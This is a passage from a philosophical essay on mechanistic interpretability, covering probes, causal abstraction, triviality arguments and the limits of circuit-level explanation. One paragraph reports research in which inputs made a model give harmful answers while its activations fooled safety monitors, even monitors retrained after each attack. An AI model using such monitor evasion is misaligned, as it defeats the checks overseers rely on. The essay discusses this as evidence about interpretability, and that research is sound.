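An explanation of a system's behaviour has to pick out the parts that make a difference to it, so the mechanist's case doesn't have to rest on an analogy with biology. Philosophers have long mocked the idea that opium makes people sleep because it tends to make people sleep, which *Mechanistic Mayhem* (Hochstein) gives as an example of merely redescribing what one set out to explain. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner find a similar mistake in discussions of language models, when people say that a model only predicts the next word, or only multiplies matrices, as if this settled what it can do. They argue that even a complete formula for the network would be useless on its own for explaining its behaviour in a specific context. Woodward's interventions are the way to find the parts that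 make a difference to that behaviour.

This is also why Millière and Buckner distrust explanations based only on reading a network's activations. Researchers often train a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict some property of the input from the activations. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but this wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they hold that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information in its task, and the network can get the property wrong.

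An experiment on BERT, an early language model, shows how researchers can test whether a model uses the information they find in its activations. In "the author that the critics admire writes well", the verb "writes" has to agree with "author", not with the nearer noun "critics", which is inside a relative clause. Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) hid the verb and found directions in BERT's activations that distinguished words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They then shifted the activations for the hidden verb along those directions, changing as little else as possible. BERT made more agreement errors when they shifted the activations towards wrongly marking the verb as inside the clause, and fewer when they shifted them further towards marking it as outside. BERT was therefore using information about relative clauses to make verbs agree, as linguists would expect.

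Showing that a network uses a piece of information still leaves out most of the mechanism. Millière and Buckner's best example of a fuller account is the induction head, which helps language models continue a pattern. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Suppose the text is "the cat sat on the mat. The cat". One head stores at each word's position which word came just before it, so the position of "sat" stores "cat". In the next layer, the induction head uses the second "cat" to find the position that stores "cat" as the previous word. That position is "sat", so the head makes "sat" more likely as the next word.

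This account meets Bechtel and Abrahamsen's requirements because it identifies the parts, describes what each does, and shows why the first head must act before the second, which would otherwise have nothing to match. It also applies to nonsense words that are new to the model, because the procedure doesn't depend on which words fill the pattern. If explaining how a system works can ever be enough to explain why it behaves as it does, this account is enough. But Millière and Buckner acknowledge that much of this research uses toy models, which are easier to interpret than full language models.

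### Four conditions on an explanation

For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an explanation of a network belongs to mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions: it must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the network alone. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. A chatbot adds a procedure for choosing among these, and often search tools or a loop that runs the model many times. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave these additions to other research, though they accept that the whole system is what acts in the world. An explanation of the network may therefore be only part of an explanation of what an AI agent did.

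An ontic explanation refers to real things. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of a pen that fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which then pushed the pen. This explanation describes a chain of causes but is not ontic, because there is no aether. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces the steps from cause to effect without gaps. For example, a heated metal rod expands because its atoms vibrate more and so move further apart. Citing the law that all metals expand when heated does not trace these steps. The causal-mechanistic condition also excludes explaining something by its purpose, such as saying that the heart exists to pump blood. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation falsifiable if it yields testable predictions. The account of the curve detectors predicted that they would respond to curves of any colour, and the test could have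 shown that they did not.

The ontic condition is hard to check because we can't directly observe whether a feature is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in electrons, which is that a long run of successful predictions would be a miracle if the theory behind them were far from the truth. So if an account correctly predicts the activations at every layer and the results of interventions, its features are probably real too. But success on only one kind of test is limited evidence. The alignment that labelled part of BERT's ninth layer "entailment" passed every swap test, although those dimensions seem to have stored two separate words.

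Philosophers also use "ontic" for a view about what explanations are. On this view, which Hochstein describes, the cut brake line itself explains a car crash, rather than anything people say about it. Taken literally, no causal translation is then an explanation, because a translation is a description and the mechanism is in the network. On the rival, epistemic view, explanations are answers people give to why-questions. Bechtel, for instance, objects that "mechanisms do not explain themselves". The disagreement matters less than it seems for judging translations, because those who hold the ontic view still rate descriptions by whether they identify the mechanism responsible, and an answer that names the wrong mechanism is a bad answer on the epistemic view too.

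### Behaviour, and more than one way to divide a network

Williams and colleagues criticise researchers' habit of contrasting mechanisms inside the network with mere behaviour outside it. Researchers need to study behaviour to find out what needs explaining, and odd failures can also be clues to the mechanism. For example, the small hand-built network for the same-or-different task gives a wrong answer when one pair differs slightly and the other enormously. An algorithm that only checks whether each pair matches would never make this mistake, so a person who noticed it could rule out that algorithm without looking at the weights.

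Their warning against assuming a single true division into parts is relevant to much recent work that uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the activations of the first as combinations of many features, with only a few active at a time. Rabiza describes how Anthropic researchers used one in 2023 to divide a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. But the researchers choose how many features the autoencoder can learn, and when they allow more, a broad feature tends to split into several narrower ones. Rabiza likens this to a knob for adjusting the resolution, while others worry that it leaves no way to tell which features are the real ones. Williams and colleagues think these critics assume too much, because a coarse division may be better for controlling the outputs and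 a fine one for detecting deception, and both can be accurate.

This is a good answer when the divisions are compatible, like those on maps of a city's postcodes and electoral wards, but not when the accounts conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to two groups of researchers who produced apparently valid explanations of the same model doing the same algorithmic task. The mechanisms they proposed are inconsistent with each other, so at least one explanation must be wrong about something, whatever its purpose.

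### If a network is a piece of mathematics

All of this assumes there are causes inside a network. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, denies this. Textbooks define a trained network as a mathematical function, without mentioning any machine. It is also software, which several philosophers regard as an abstract specification that many computers can carry out. If a faulty chip produces the wrong number, we blame the chip and don't conclude that the network computes a different function. Buijsman concludes that the network is distinct from any computer running it, and that strictly speaking nothing in it causes anything, just as 7 and 5 don't cause 12.

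Buijsman keeps most of the apparatus of causal explanation but replaces causes with counterfactual dependence, meaning that the output would have been different if the input, or some unit's activation, had been different. He argues that changes to a network can still meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention once the word "cause" is removed from them. But mathematical dependence often runs both ways. For example, the method for finding what someone should have changed to get a loan calculates back from the desired output to an input. Buijsman therefore has to show why the input explains the output and not the reverse, the same problem as with the flagpole and its shadow. He answers that any computer that runs the network has to start with the input and finish with the output.

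The mechanist can build on this answer. Buijsman accepts that a computer running a network is going through a causal process, and he relies on the order of that process. If the physical run gives the explanation its direction, it's natural to think the explanation is about that run. The event to be explained is often physical anyway, such as a particular computer displaying the word "goblin" to a particular user. An interchange intervention also involves a physical cause and a physical effect, because researchers overwrite numbers in a computer's memory and this changes the numbers it calculates afterwards.

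A strict mechanist may still object that the units aren't physical parts. Engineers rarely build a device for each unit. They usually use chips that simulate the whole network by multiplying arrays of numbers. Rabiza replies that an account of a network is a mechanism sketch, which deliberately omits some structural detail. That detail rarely matters, because any hardware that can reliably distinguish the numbers will carry out the same computation, but it does matter if, for example, a driverless car's processor is too slow. The reply justifies leaving out the hardware, but it also suggests that the account is unfinished, since Craver used "mechanism sketch" for an explanation that is still incomplete.

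Buijsman's argument is stronger for facts that don't depend on any particular mechanism. Suppose that more women than men carry a disease, and a company wants software to estimate each person's risk. A theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) shows that, with rare exceptions, the estimates must be unfair in at least one of several ways. For example, they may be too high or too low on average for one sex, or healthy women may get higher estimates than healthy men. The theorem explains why the company can't remove every kind of unfairness at once. Tracing the software's circuits would wrongly suggest that a better circuit could have solved the problem.

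### When a network has another route

Some AI safety researchers accept that networks contain causes, but doubt that finding them will help much. They criticise what they call the causal-mechanistic paradigm, the belief that researchers can break an AI system into causal components and use these to explain its behaviour precisely. Their main objection is that a network can produce the same behaviour in many different ways.

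Part of their evidence is that models compensate when researchers remove a component. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that later layers in a version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, typically made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. The rest of the evidence comes from attacks on monitors that check a model's activations for signs of harmful output. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model give harmful answers while its activations looked harmless. Their attacks worked more than 90 per cent of the time, and the monitors caught almost none of them. In one experiment, the defenders retrained their monitor after every attack, and the attackers still beat it more than 70 times.

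Mechanists have a good reply to the first finding. When someone loses a kidney, the other one grows and takes over much of the work. Physiologists include this compensation in their account of how the body works, rather than concluding that kidneys have no mechanism, and researchers can do the same for a network. Kästner and Crook add that systems can be more or less decomposable, and that researchers can find out how decomposable networks are only by trying to decompose them.

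The attacks on monitors are more worrying, though they count mainly against reading activations without tracing their effects. A monitor can learn which patterns usually accompany harmful answers even if nobody has shown that those patterns cause them. Millière and Buckner found the same weakness in probes. But the attacks also suggest that a model can reach a harmful answer by routes that nobody has studied. An account of one route can fully explain an answer reached that way, but guaranteeing that the model will never give a harmful answer requires knowing about all the routes.

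## Can a correct translation be empty?

A causal translation can pass every test and still reveal very little about a system if almost any other translation would also have passed. Philosophers raised this worry about computation in general long before anyone could search for an alignment in a trained network.

### Rocks and walls

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves through a list of states according to fixed rules. Suppose a traffic light goes from red to green to red to green, changing once a minute. Over the same minutes, a rock in the morning sun warms from 10 degrees to 11, then 12, then 13. If "red" means 10 or 12 degrees and "green" means 11 or 13, the rock goes through the same sequence as the light. This kind of matching works for any sequence of states and any object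 that keeps changing. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure. Both philosophers used such examples to argue against the idea that having a mind means running the right program.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that these mappings cover only what actually happened. A real traffic light's controller also has a rule for what to do if a pedestrian presses the button, and nothing about the rock's temperature corresponds to that rule. Chalmers admitted that requiring a mapping to cover such rules isn't enough, since a clock with a dial attached could meet that requirement for some very simple automata. He therefore also required that the machine's overall state have parts, that each part correspond to a separate part of the object,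 and that the causal relations among the parts match.

Causal abstraction is a more exact version of this demand, and many philosophers expected such demands to solve the problem.

### A circuit that skips a comparison

Geiger and colleagues' circuit with the idle variable, for the same-or-different task, suggests that the problem remains. Its inner variables, D1 and D2, hold only the first comparison and the final answer, but a map can recover the second comparison, B2, by checking whether D1 and D2 are equal.

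| D1 (first pair matches) | D2 (final answer) | B1 (first pair matches) | B2 (second pair matches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the four rows has a different pair of values on the right, so the map is one-to-one. On the input (1,1,0,1), for example, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B2 is 0, which is correct because the last two pictures differ.

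Suppose a researcher asks what the answer would have been if the first pair had counted as different. In the three-gate algorithm, this means fixing B1 at 0. B2 is also 0, so the answer changes from no to yes. In the circuit, the researcher has to fix D1 at 0 and replace D2's rule with XOR of the last two inputs, which gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. D2 then becomes 1 and the output is yes, as in the algorithm. B2 is still 0, so the researcher has changed one comparison and left the other alone. The new rule also depends on which comparisons the researcher has already fixed. If B2 was fixed beforehand, D2 no longer responds to the last two pictures, and fixing B1 as well makes D2 a constant.

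Many people would deny that this circuit runs the three-gate algorithm, because it has no gate that compares only the last two pictures until the researcher installs one. When researchers swap rotated activations in a trained network, they at least leave the later weights alone, so the network itself has to turn the altered state into the right answer. Geiger and colleagues count the translation as correct, even though they accept that no set of the circuit's states can stand for "the two shapes are the same" and that one has to point to an operation on the circuit instead.

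### A proof for almost any network

The circuit is contrived, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved something similar about neural networks in general. Suppose the alignment map can be any one-to-one function of each layer's activations. Then, under five assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is a correct abstraction of every network that solves it. The match holds for all interventions that use values from other inputs or from earlier swaps, including every interchange intervention.

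One assumption is that the inputs are countable, meaning that they could in principle all be numbered, as texts and digital images can. Another is that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input. For every possible answer, each layer must also have some activations that lead to it. The network needs a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and at least one spare unit in each layer. Finally, the network has to solve the task.

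These assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer (the kind of network behind these models) with random weights almost certainly gives different inputs different activations. But the assumptions exclude some networks. The hand-built network for the same-or-different task has the same activations in its first hidden layer whether the first pair is (1,1) or (0,0). No map can recover the first picture from that layer, so an algorithm that still needs this information there can't match the network.

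The proof uses a map that carries out the algorithm itself. The network must solve the same-or-different task and keep its inputs distinct. Each input can be read as a binary number, so (1,1,0,1) is 13 and (0,1,1,1) is 7. The map recodes a layer so that on input 13, every new coordinate holds 13. It reserves one coordinate for B1 and another for B2. A 13 in either coordinate identifies the input, which is enough to calculate what that variable's value should be.

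Next, a researcher copies B1's coordinate from input 7 into the run on input 13. The layer now holds one coordinate from input 7 and the rest from input 13, a combination that no input produces. The map has to turn this combination back into activations before the network can continue, and the map's builder can choose which ones. The two members of input 7's first pair differ from each other, as do those of input 13's second pair, so the algorithm's output is yes. The builder therefore picks activations that make the network output yes and that the map hasn't already used. Some are always left, because there are only countably many combinations but a continuous range of activations that lead to each answer.

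Every swap now has the effect the algorithm predicts, because the builder looked up the prediction first. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, in which something fits the cases used to build it but captures nothing that carries over to others. Their proof shows that such a map exists, but not that a computer could learn one from examples, so they also tried to train one.

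### Maps that solve the task themselves

For these experiments, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps. Each step can run backwards, so the map is one-to-one. Adding layers makes it more powerful.

They first repeated the original experiment with distributed alignment search, training a network with three layers of 16 units on the same-or-different task. Rotations again found the two comparisons much more easily in the first layer than in the third. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. The second result alone gives no reason to think that the network makes the comparisons early and has combined them by the third layer. In networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, the most powerful map still reached more than 80 per cent accuracy, when guessing would score about 50.

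The results for language models were starker. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Pythia is a family of models whose developers published copies from many stages of training. The test used sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

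Only the two larger models learn this task. Yet interchange-intervention accuracy was 100 per cent for all four models when their weights were still random and the map was a reversible network. A model with random weights has learned no English, so the ability to pick the right name must have come from training the map. The proof doesn't apply to these untrained models, since it assumes a network that solves the task. The two smaller models scored lower after full training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the models' activations had bunched together by then, which would make the information harder for the map to extract.

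Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. The model began to master the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was almost perfect from the beginning. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. A linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. The simplicity of the map therefore seems to be informative even when the score isn't. As training proceeds, a simpler map is enough, presumably because the network computes more of the answer itself. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but they can't justify the preference formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so it may also have been computing part of the answer.

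### When the search for a map fails

Sutter and colleagues had difficulty learning the maps that their proof describes, and Geiger and colleagues take some comfort from this. Geiger and colleagues write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps. That claim is too sweeping, given the perfect scores on random models, but some searches did fail.

One algorithm that failed uses the identity of the first object as its intermediate variable. It scored about 50 per cent on the same-or-different network with every kind of map. To check whether the network had discarded the object's identity, Sutter and colleagues ran it on 1.28 million random inputs, ten times over, and never found two inputs with the same activations. The map could learn 1,000 swaps almost perfectly, but with 1.28 million its accuracy stayed below about 55 per cent, even on the swaps it was trained on.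 A suitable map therefore probably exists but is too complicated for the reversible network they used.

Their measurements suggest why. Among the raw inputs, the closest pairs that agree on both comparisons are about half as far apart as the closest pairs that disagree on at least one. In the network's first layer, that ratio falls to about a twentieth. Training had almost merged the inputs that the three-gate algorithm treats alike, and a map for the first-object algorithm would have to separate them again. This is evidence about the network itself, and it favours the three-gate algorithm.

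The method also failed when the names changed. The main Pythia experiment tested the map on new sentences with familiar names. When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model on names that had not been used to fit the map, they could no longer find a working alignment for the version with random weights, so its earlier perfect score had depended on familiar names. For the trained version, the reversible network was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that some correct translations have more to do with the network than others, and it is why many researchers now look to generalisation for what a correct translation can lack.

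The remaining failure was probably an accident. One of five further copies of the same model, trained from different random starting points, had learned the task, but the search found no alignment for it even with a powerful map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to poor training of the map. If they are right, a failed search, like a successful one, is weak evidence about whether a network runs an algorithm.

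### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Rival translations can also arise without powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check huge numbers of candidate explanations. Their main example computes XOR and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. They count 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could follow. One formula checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. An explanation should presumably identify the right formula and show where in the network each step happens.

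They tried both usual research strategies. The circuit-first strategy is to find a part of the network that can do the task alone, and then work out what its units do. They deleted units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that would fit the activations of each circuit's units. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

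The algorithm-first strategy starts with a formula and looks for groups of units that could hold its intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tested only two formulas and required perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. They found 159 alignments, with some for each formula.

A stricter test might reject many of the 45,543 interpretations, because a circuit that can compute XOR once everything else is deleted may not be how the whole network computes it. The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss. Each passed every swap and used the network's own units, without rotating or otherwise redefining them, so restricting the maps to linear ones would not have excluded them.

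The problem grew with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. This may be encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

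Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one extra unit is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different account. They also consider whether having many explanations matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to control the XOR network can likewise pick any alignment that works. But this doesn't help someone who wants to know which formula the network uses, unless it uses both.

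### Allowing only simple maps

The most common response to the proof by Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Their construction needs a map that can treat every state separately, which a linear map can't do. Linear maps also suit the weighted sums that each layer computes from the previous one, but they miss non-linear codes like those in the networks that repeat sequences of symbols. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers face a dilemma, because they may miss what the network is doing if they allow only linear maps, but can find whatever algorithm they look for if they allow any map.

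Linear maps can also produce false findings, as *Parasite Features* shows with an imaginary language model. The model correctly continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". A negative activation along one direction makes the verb singular, and a positive one makes it plural. This activation is −0.5 for both sentences. Adding a unit that is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, with no connections to any later layer, does not change the model's behaviour.

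A researcher then rotates the axes by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate combines the gender unit and the verb direction equally. Copying this coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's adds 1 to both. The verb activation rises from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model continues the man's sentence with "are". The swap makes it look as though the model uses plural verbs for women, even though the gender unit affects nothing.

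*Parasite Features* calls such false findings "parasite features". They combine a direction that separates two groups of inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. The paper proves that an invertible linear map can always link two such directions if the groups are far enough apart and compact enough. A similar proof covers rotations under stricter conditions.

The problem also occurs in real models. The researchers found a map under which a one-billion-parameter Pythia model seemed to choose singular or plural verbs according to the subject's gender. That account is too implausible to do much harm, but they also found a more plausible one in Llama 3.1, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy. The algorithm taught in schools has a variable for whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the carry variable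 from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. The researchers could not find such a variable using rotations, but they found one that worked well using a slightly more flexible map, which adds a linear step affecting only two coordinates.

However, removing those two dimensions hardly affected the model's arithmetic. Its accuracy was 98.8 per cent, compared with 99.1 per cent normally and about the same with two random dimensions removed. Networks can compensate for missing parts, so this doesn't prove that the model never used those dimensions. But the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by 10. When the researchers ran the same analysis on whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, which the model does seem to use, the two corresponding directions could line up.

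Only rotations avoided the false finding about addition, which is a reason to restrict maps to them. But the proof for rotations means that this restriction can't guarantee a genuine finding, and the 159 alignments for XOR didn't need a rotation. Researchers also need evidence that the network uses the variable when nobody intervenes.

### Keeping each concept in its own place

A different remedy is to restrict how a map may mix variables. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider a network whose activations fall into blocks, each holding one concept. They conclude that a one-to-one change of variables is guaranteed to keep every concept in its own block if it recodes the activations inside each block reversibly and then rearranges the coordinates, keeping a record of which block each came from. Any other one-to-one change breaks at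 least one abstraction built on the blocks, although it may preserve others.

This is a precise reason to suspect the circuit that skips a comparison. Recovering B1 requires D1, and recovering B2 requires both D1 and D2, so the two comparisons can't have separate places in the circuit. Zaghw and colleagues use a very similar example with two variables. After they are recoded with XOR, an intervention that used to set one variable to 0 instead copies the current value of the other.

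Choosing the blocks is difficult. If every unit of a network is its own block, the rule also forbids the 20-degree rotation that revealed the algorithm in the tiny network for AND, because that rotation mixes two units. Most researchers regard the rotation as legitimate and the XOR recoding as a cheat. Researchers can use the theorem to determine what they can safely do to blocks they already trust, but they need some other reason to trust those blocks.

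Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't seem to matter for the task, then check whether one network's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than they resemble the other network's. The result is a score from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means there is no consistent difference, in which case the two networks probably share an algorithm.

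They tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for the task, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs that matched a sorting network with a counting network averaged 0.01. On the task of identifying who received the mango, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier work by other researchers, who had found different circuits in the two families.

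These results count against the idea that there is no fact about which algorithm a network runs. All 600 networks gave nearly the same answers, yet researchers could still tell from their activations which procedure each one followed. But the method still has some of the earlier problems. It measures similarity by how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's, and researchers first have to decide which parts don't matter, a step for which Méloux and colleagues found many equally good answers. The method also can't explain a network's behaviour by itself, because knowing that two networks work alike doesn't tell us how either works.

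### Running an algorithm and being explained by it

Geiger and colleagues accept the proof's conclusion that, in a minimal sense of "runs", a network that meets the five assumptions runs every algorithm for its task. They also suggest using the proof to find interventions that control the network. But they deny that running an algorithm in this sense is enough for the algorithm to explain what the network does.

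On this view, the two formulas for XOR need not conflict, because one network can run both. We still have to decide which of the correct translations explains the network's behaviour. Some philosophers would allow only translations that pick out "natural" variables, or would require independent evidence about what an internal state represents. Geiger and colleagues point out that neither condition follows from Woodward's account, on which an explanation only has to provide control and answer what-if questions. By that standard, they think, even a bizarre translation seems impeccable. They find it hard to see what more someone could want when explaining just one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time.

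This seems to concede too much. Whoever builds the map in the proof looks up the algorithm's answer to each what-if question and then chooses activations that produce it. The same method would have worked for a rival algorithm, so a successful translation gives no reason to prefer one algorithm to the other, even for a single behaviour. A person who asked why the network said yes after a swap would learn only that the map had put it into a state that leads to yes. That explanation is empty in the same way as saying that opium makes people sleep because it has the power to cause sleep.

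Geiger and colleagues suggest that a good explanation should use variables native to the way the system works, so that it also holds for inputs nobody has tried. They expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task. They also apply the point to people. If a child solved the same-or-different task in the way the circuit with the idle variable does, the three-gate algorithm would be a correct translation of what happened in her brain. But it would be odd to explain her success by saying that she noticed whether the two faces had the same expression, because she never compared them separately.

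## Can a complete causal account be at the wrong level to explain?

A list of every unit in a network, with its weights and its rule, is already a correct causal model of the network. It requires no ingenious map, so a researcher has no chance to build the answer into one. But Hilary Putnam, who argued that a rock runs every finite automaton, also gave the best-known reason to doubt that such an account explains what a system does.

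### The square peg

In *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975), Putnam imagines a board with a square hole one inch high and a round hole one inch across. He asks why a cubical peg 15/16 of an inch high goes through the square hole but not the round one.

A physicist could treat the peg and the board as lattices of atoms, work out the forces that hold each lattice together, and calculate every path the peg could take. Some paths would lead through the square hole and none through the round one. A carpenter would say that the peg and the board are rigid, and that the peg is small enough for the square hole but too big for the round one, since its face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner.

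Putnam allows that the physicist might be able to do the calculation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The laws of physics and a full description of the atoms entail that the peg goes through the square hole and not the round one.
2. The rigidity, sizes and shapes of the peg and the board entail the same thing, whatever the two consist of.
3. An explanation is better if it brings out the relevant features and laws, and better if it is more general.
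4. The carpenter's account does both, while the physicist's calculation hides the relevant features among facts that make no difference.
5. So the calculation is either no explanation or "just a terrible explanation".

He concludes that physics may not explain a thing's behaviour even if the thing is made entirely of matter. He thinks this is true of people. "We could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter," he writes, because our psychology depends on how we are organised.

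The two virtues in the third premise help in different ways. Leaving out the irrelevant helps to explain this particular peg, and would do so even if no other pegs existed. If someone planed the peg down to 0.7 inches, it would go through the round hole, but swapping a few carbon atoms would change nothing. The carpenter's account makes this obvious. The physicist would have to repeat the calculation for each change, and would get the right answer every time without learning what the successful cases had in common.

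The carpenter's account also covers steel and plastic pegs, whereas an account of exactly these molecules in these places will never apply to another peg. But a general statement needn't explain much. "Nothing goes through a hole unless some path leads through it" is true of everything and doesn't explain the peg. The value of generality also depends on which other cases interest us, as Putnam admits. Relevance therefore seems the stronger part of his argument, and it brings much of the generality with it, since an account that never mentions wood applies to steel as well.

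In *Putnam on reductionism* (1974), Lugg answered an earlier version of the argument. He pointed out that one could call every such deduction an explanation and add that some explanations aren't revealing. This is mostly a dispute about a word, and anyone who calls the deduction a "terrible explanation" has already accepted Lugg's point. His other objection is more serious. Putnam had argued that physics alone can't yield the laws of economics, because the deduction also needs facts that are accidental from the point of view of physics. Lugg replied that the same is true of the peg, since no law of physics requires these atoms to form a cube. It is true even within physics, where Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from Newton's only if the sun is much heavier than the planets and they are all far apart, yet people still say that Kepler's laws reduce to Newton's.

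The peg example therefore shows that someone can have a complete and correct account of a system's smallest parts and still lack the explanation they wanted. A unit-by-unit account of a network may have the same problem, even though the example doesn't show that higher levels are independent of physics.

### Explaining a capacity by taking it apart

A peg is simple enough to explain by its shape, but a system that can multiply or understand speech needs a more elaborate explanation. The philosopher Robert Cummins described a suitable kind in *Functional analysis* (1975), and in 1977 he applied his ideas to computer programs. He starts from dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way in certain conditions. We can explain some of them with a general law. A cork released under water rises because the water pushes it up with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces,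 which is more than the cork weighs. Cummins calls this the subsumption strategy. The alternative, the analytical strategy, breaks a disposition down into simpler ones and shows how they combine.

His example in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000) is an assembly line. The line can make a complicated product because each worker or machine can do a simple task and they do these tasks in the right order. A program explains a capacity in the same way. Suppose a machine multiplies 13 by 24 by adding 13 to a running total 24 times. Adding is a simpler capacity than multiplying, and the program shows how a machine that can add can also multiply.

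This machine multiplies by doing the additions in that order, so they don't cause the multiplication in the way that a push causes a fall. A functional analysis therefore doesn't name an earlier event that brought the multiplication about. The analysis still includes causes, because each addition changes the total that the next one starts from. This is why Geiger and colleagues can treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, although they note that some philosophers disagree.

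A functional analysis also picks out the effects relevant to the explanation. A complete causal account of a heart would include both its pumping and its thumping noise, but only the pumping helps to explain circulation. Cummins adds that incidental effects can still be useful evidence. The machine that multiplies by repeated addition takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12. A machine that uses the method taught in schools, which works out 24 × 13 by adding 4 × 13 and 20 × 13, takes about the same time for both. The time taken isn't part of the ability to multiply, but it helps to show which program is running.

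On an assembly line, each task usually has its own station, which makes faults easy to find. Cummins warns that many systems don't have a separate part for each task, so breaking a capacity into tasks is different from breaking the object into parts.

### Studying a chip as if it were a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's games console. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches. That team then built a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, a far more complete record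 than neuroscientists have for a brain.

The chip's "behaviours" were three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each game starting up, with nobody playing.

They also knew what a good answer would look like, because electrical engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. It then moves numbers between small stores called registers, or sends them to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

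In the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference. Another 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (These add up to 3,511, so one of the published counts must be slightly off.) Each transistor does a small job in something like an adder, so it would be misleading to call any of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor, and a lesion that stops only that game reveals little about what the transistor's job is.

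Neuroscientists also look for cells that fire most in response to a particular stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and compared the rate of spikes with the brightness of the last pixel displayed in *Space Invaders*. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five shown in the paper was directly related to the brightness of the pixel. Their spike rates most likely matched it because both changed with the stage of the game.

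Analysing the wiring was a little more successful. An algorithm sorted the transistors around three registers into types by their connections. Some types did correspond to different roles, such as storing a value in time with the chip's clock or mostly turning 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting was far from explaining how the processor works.

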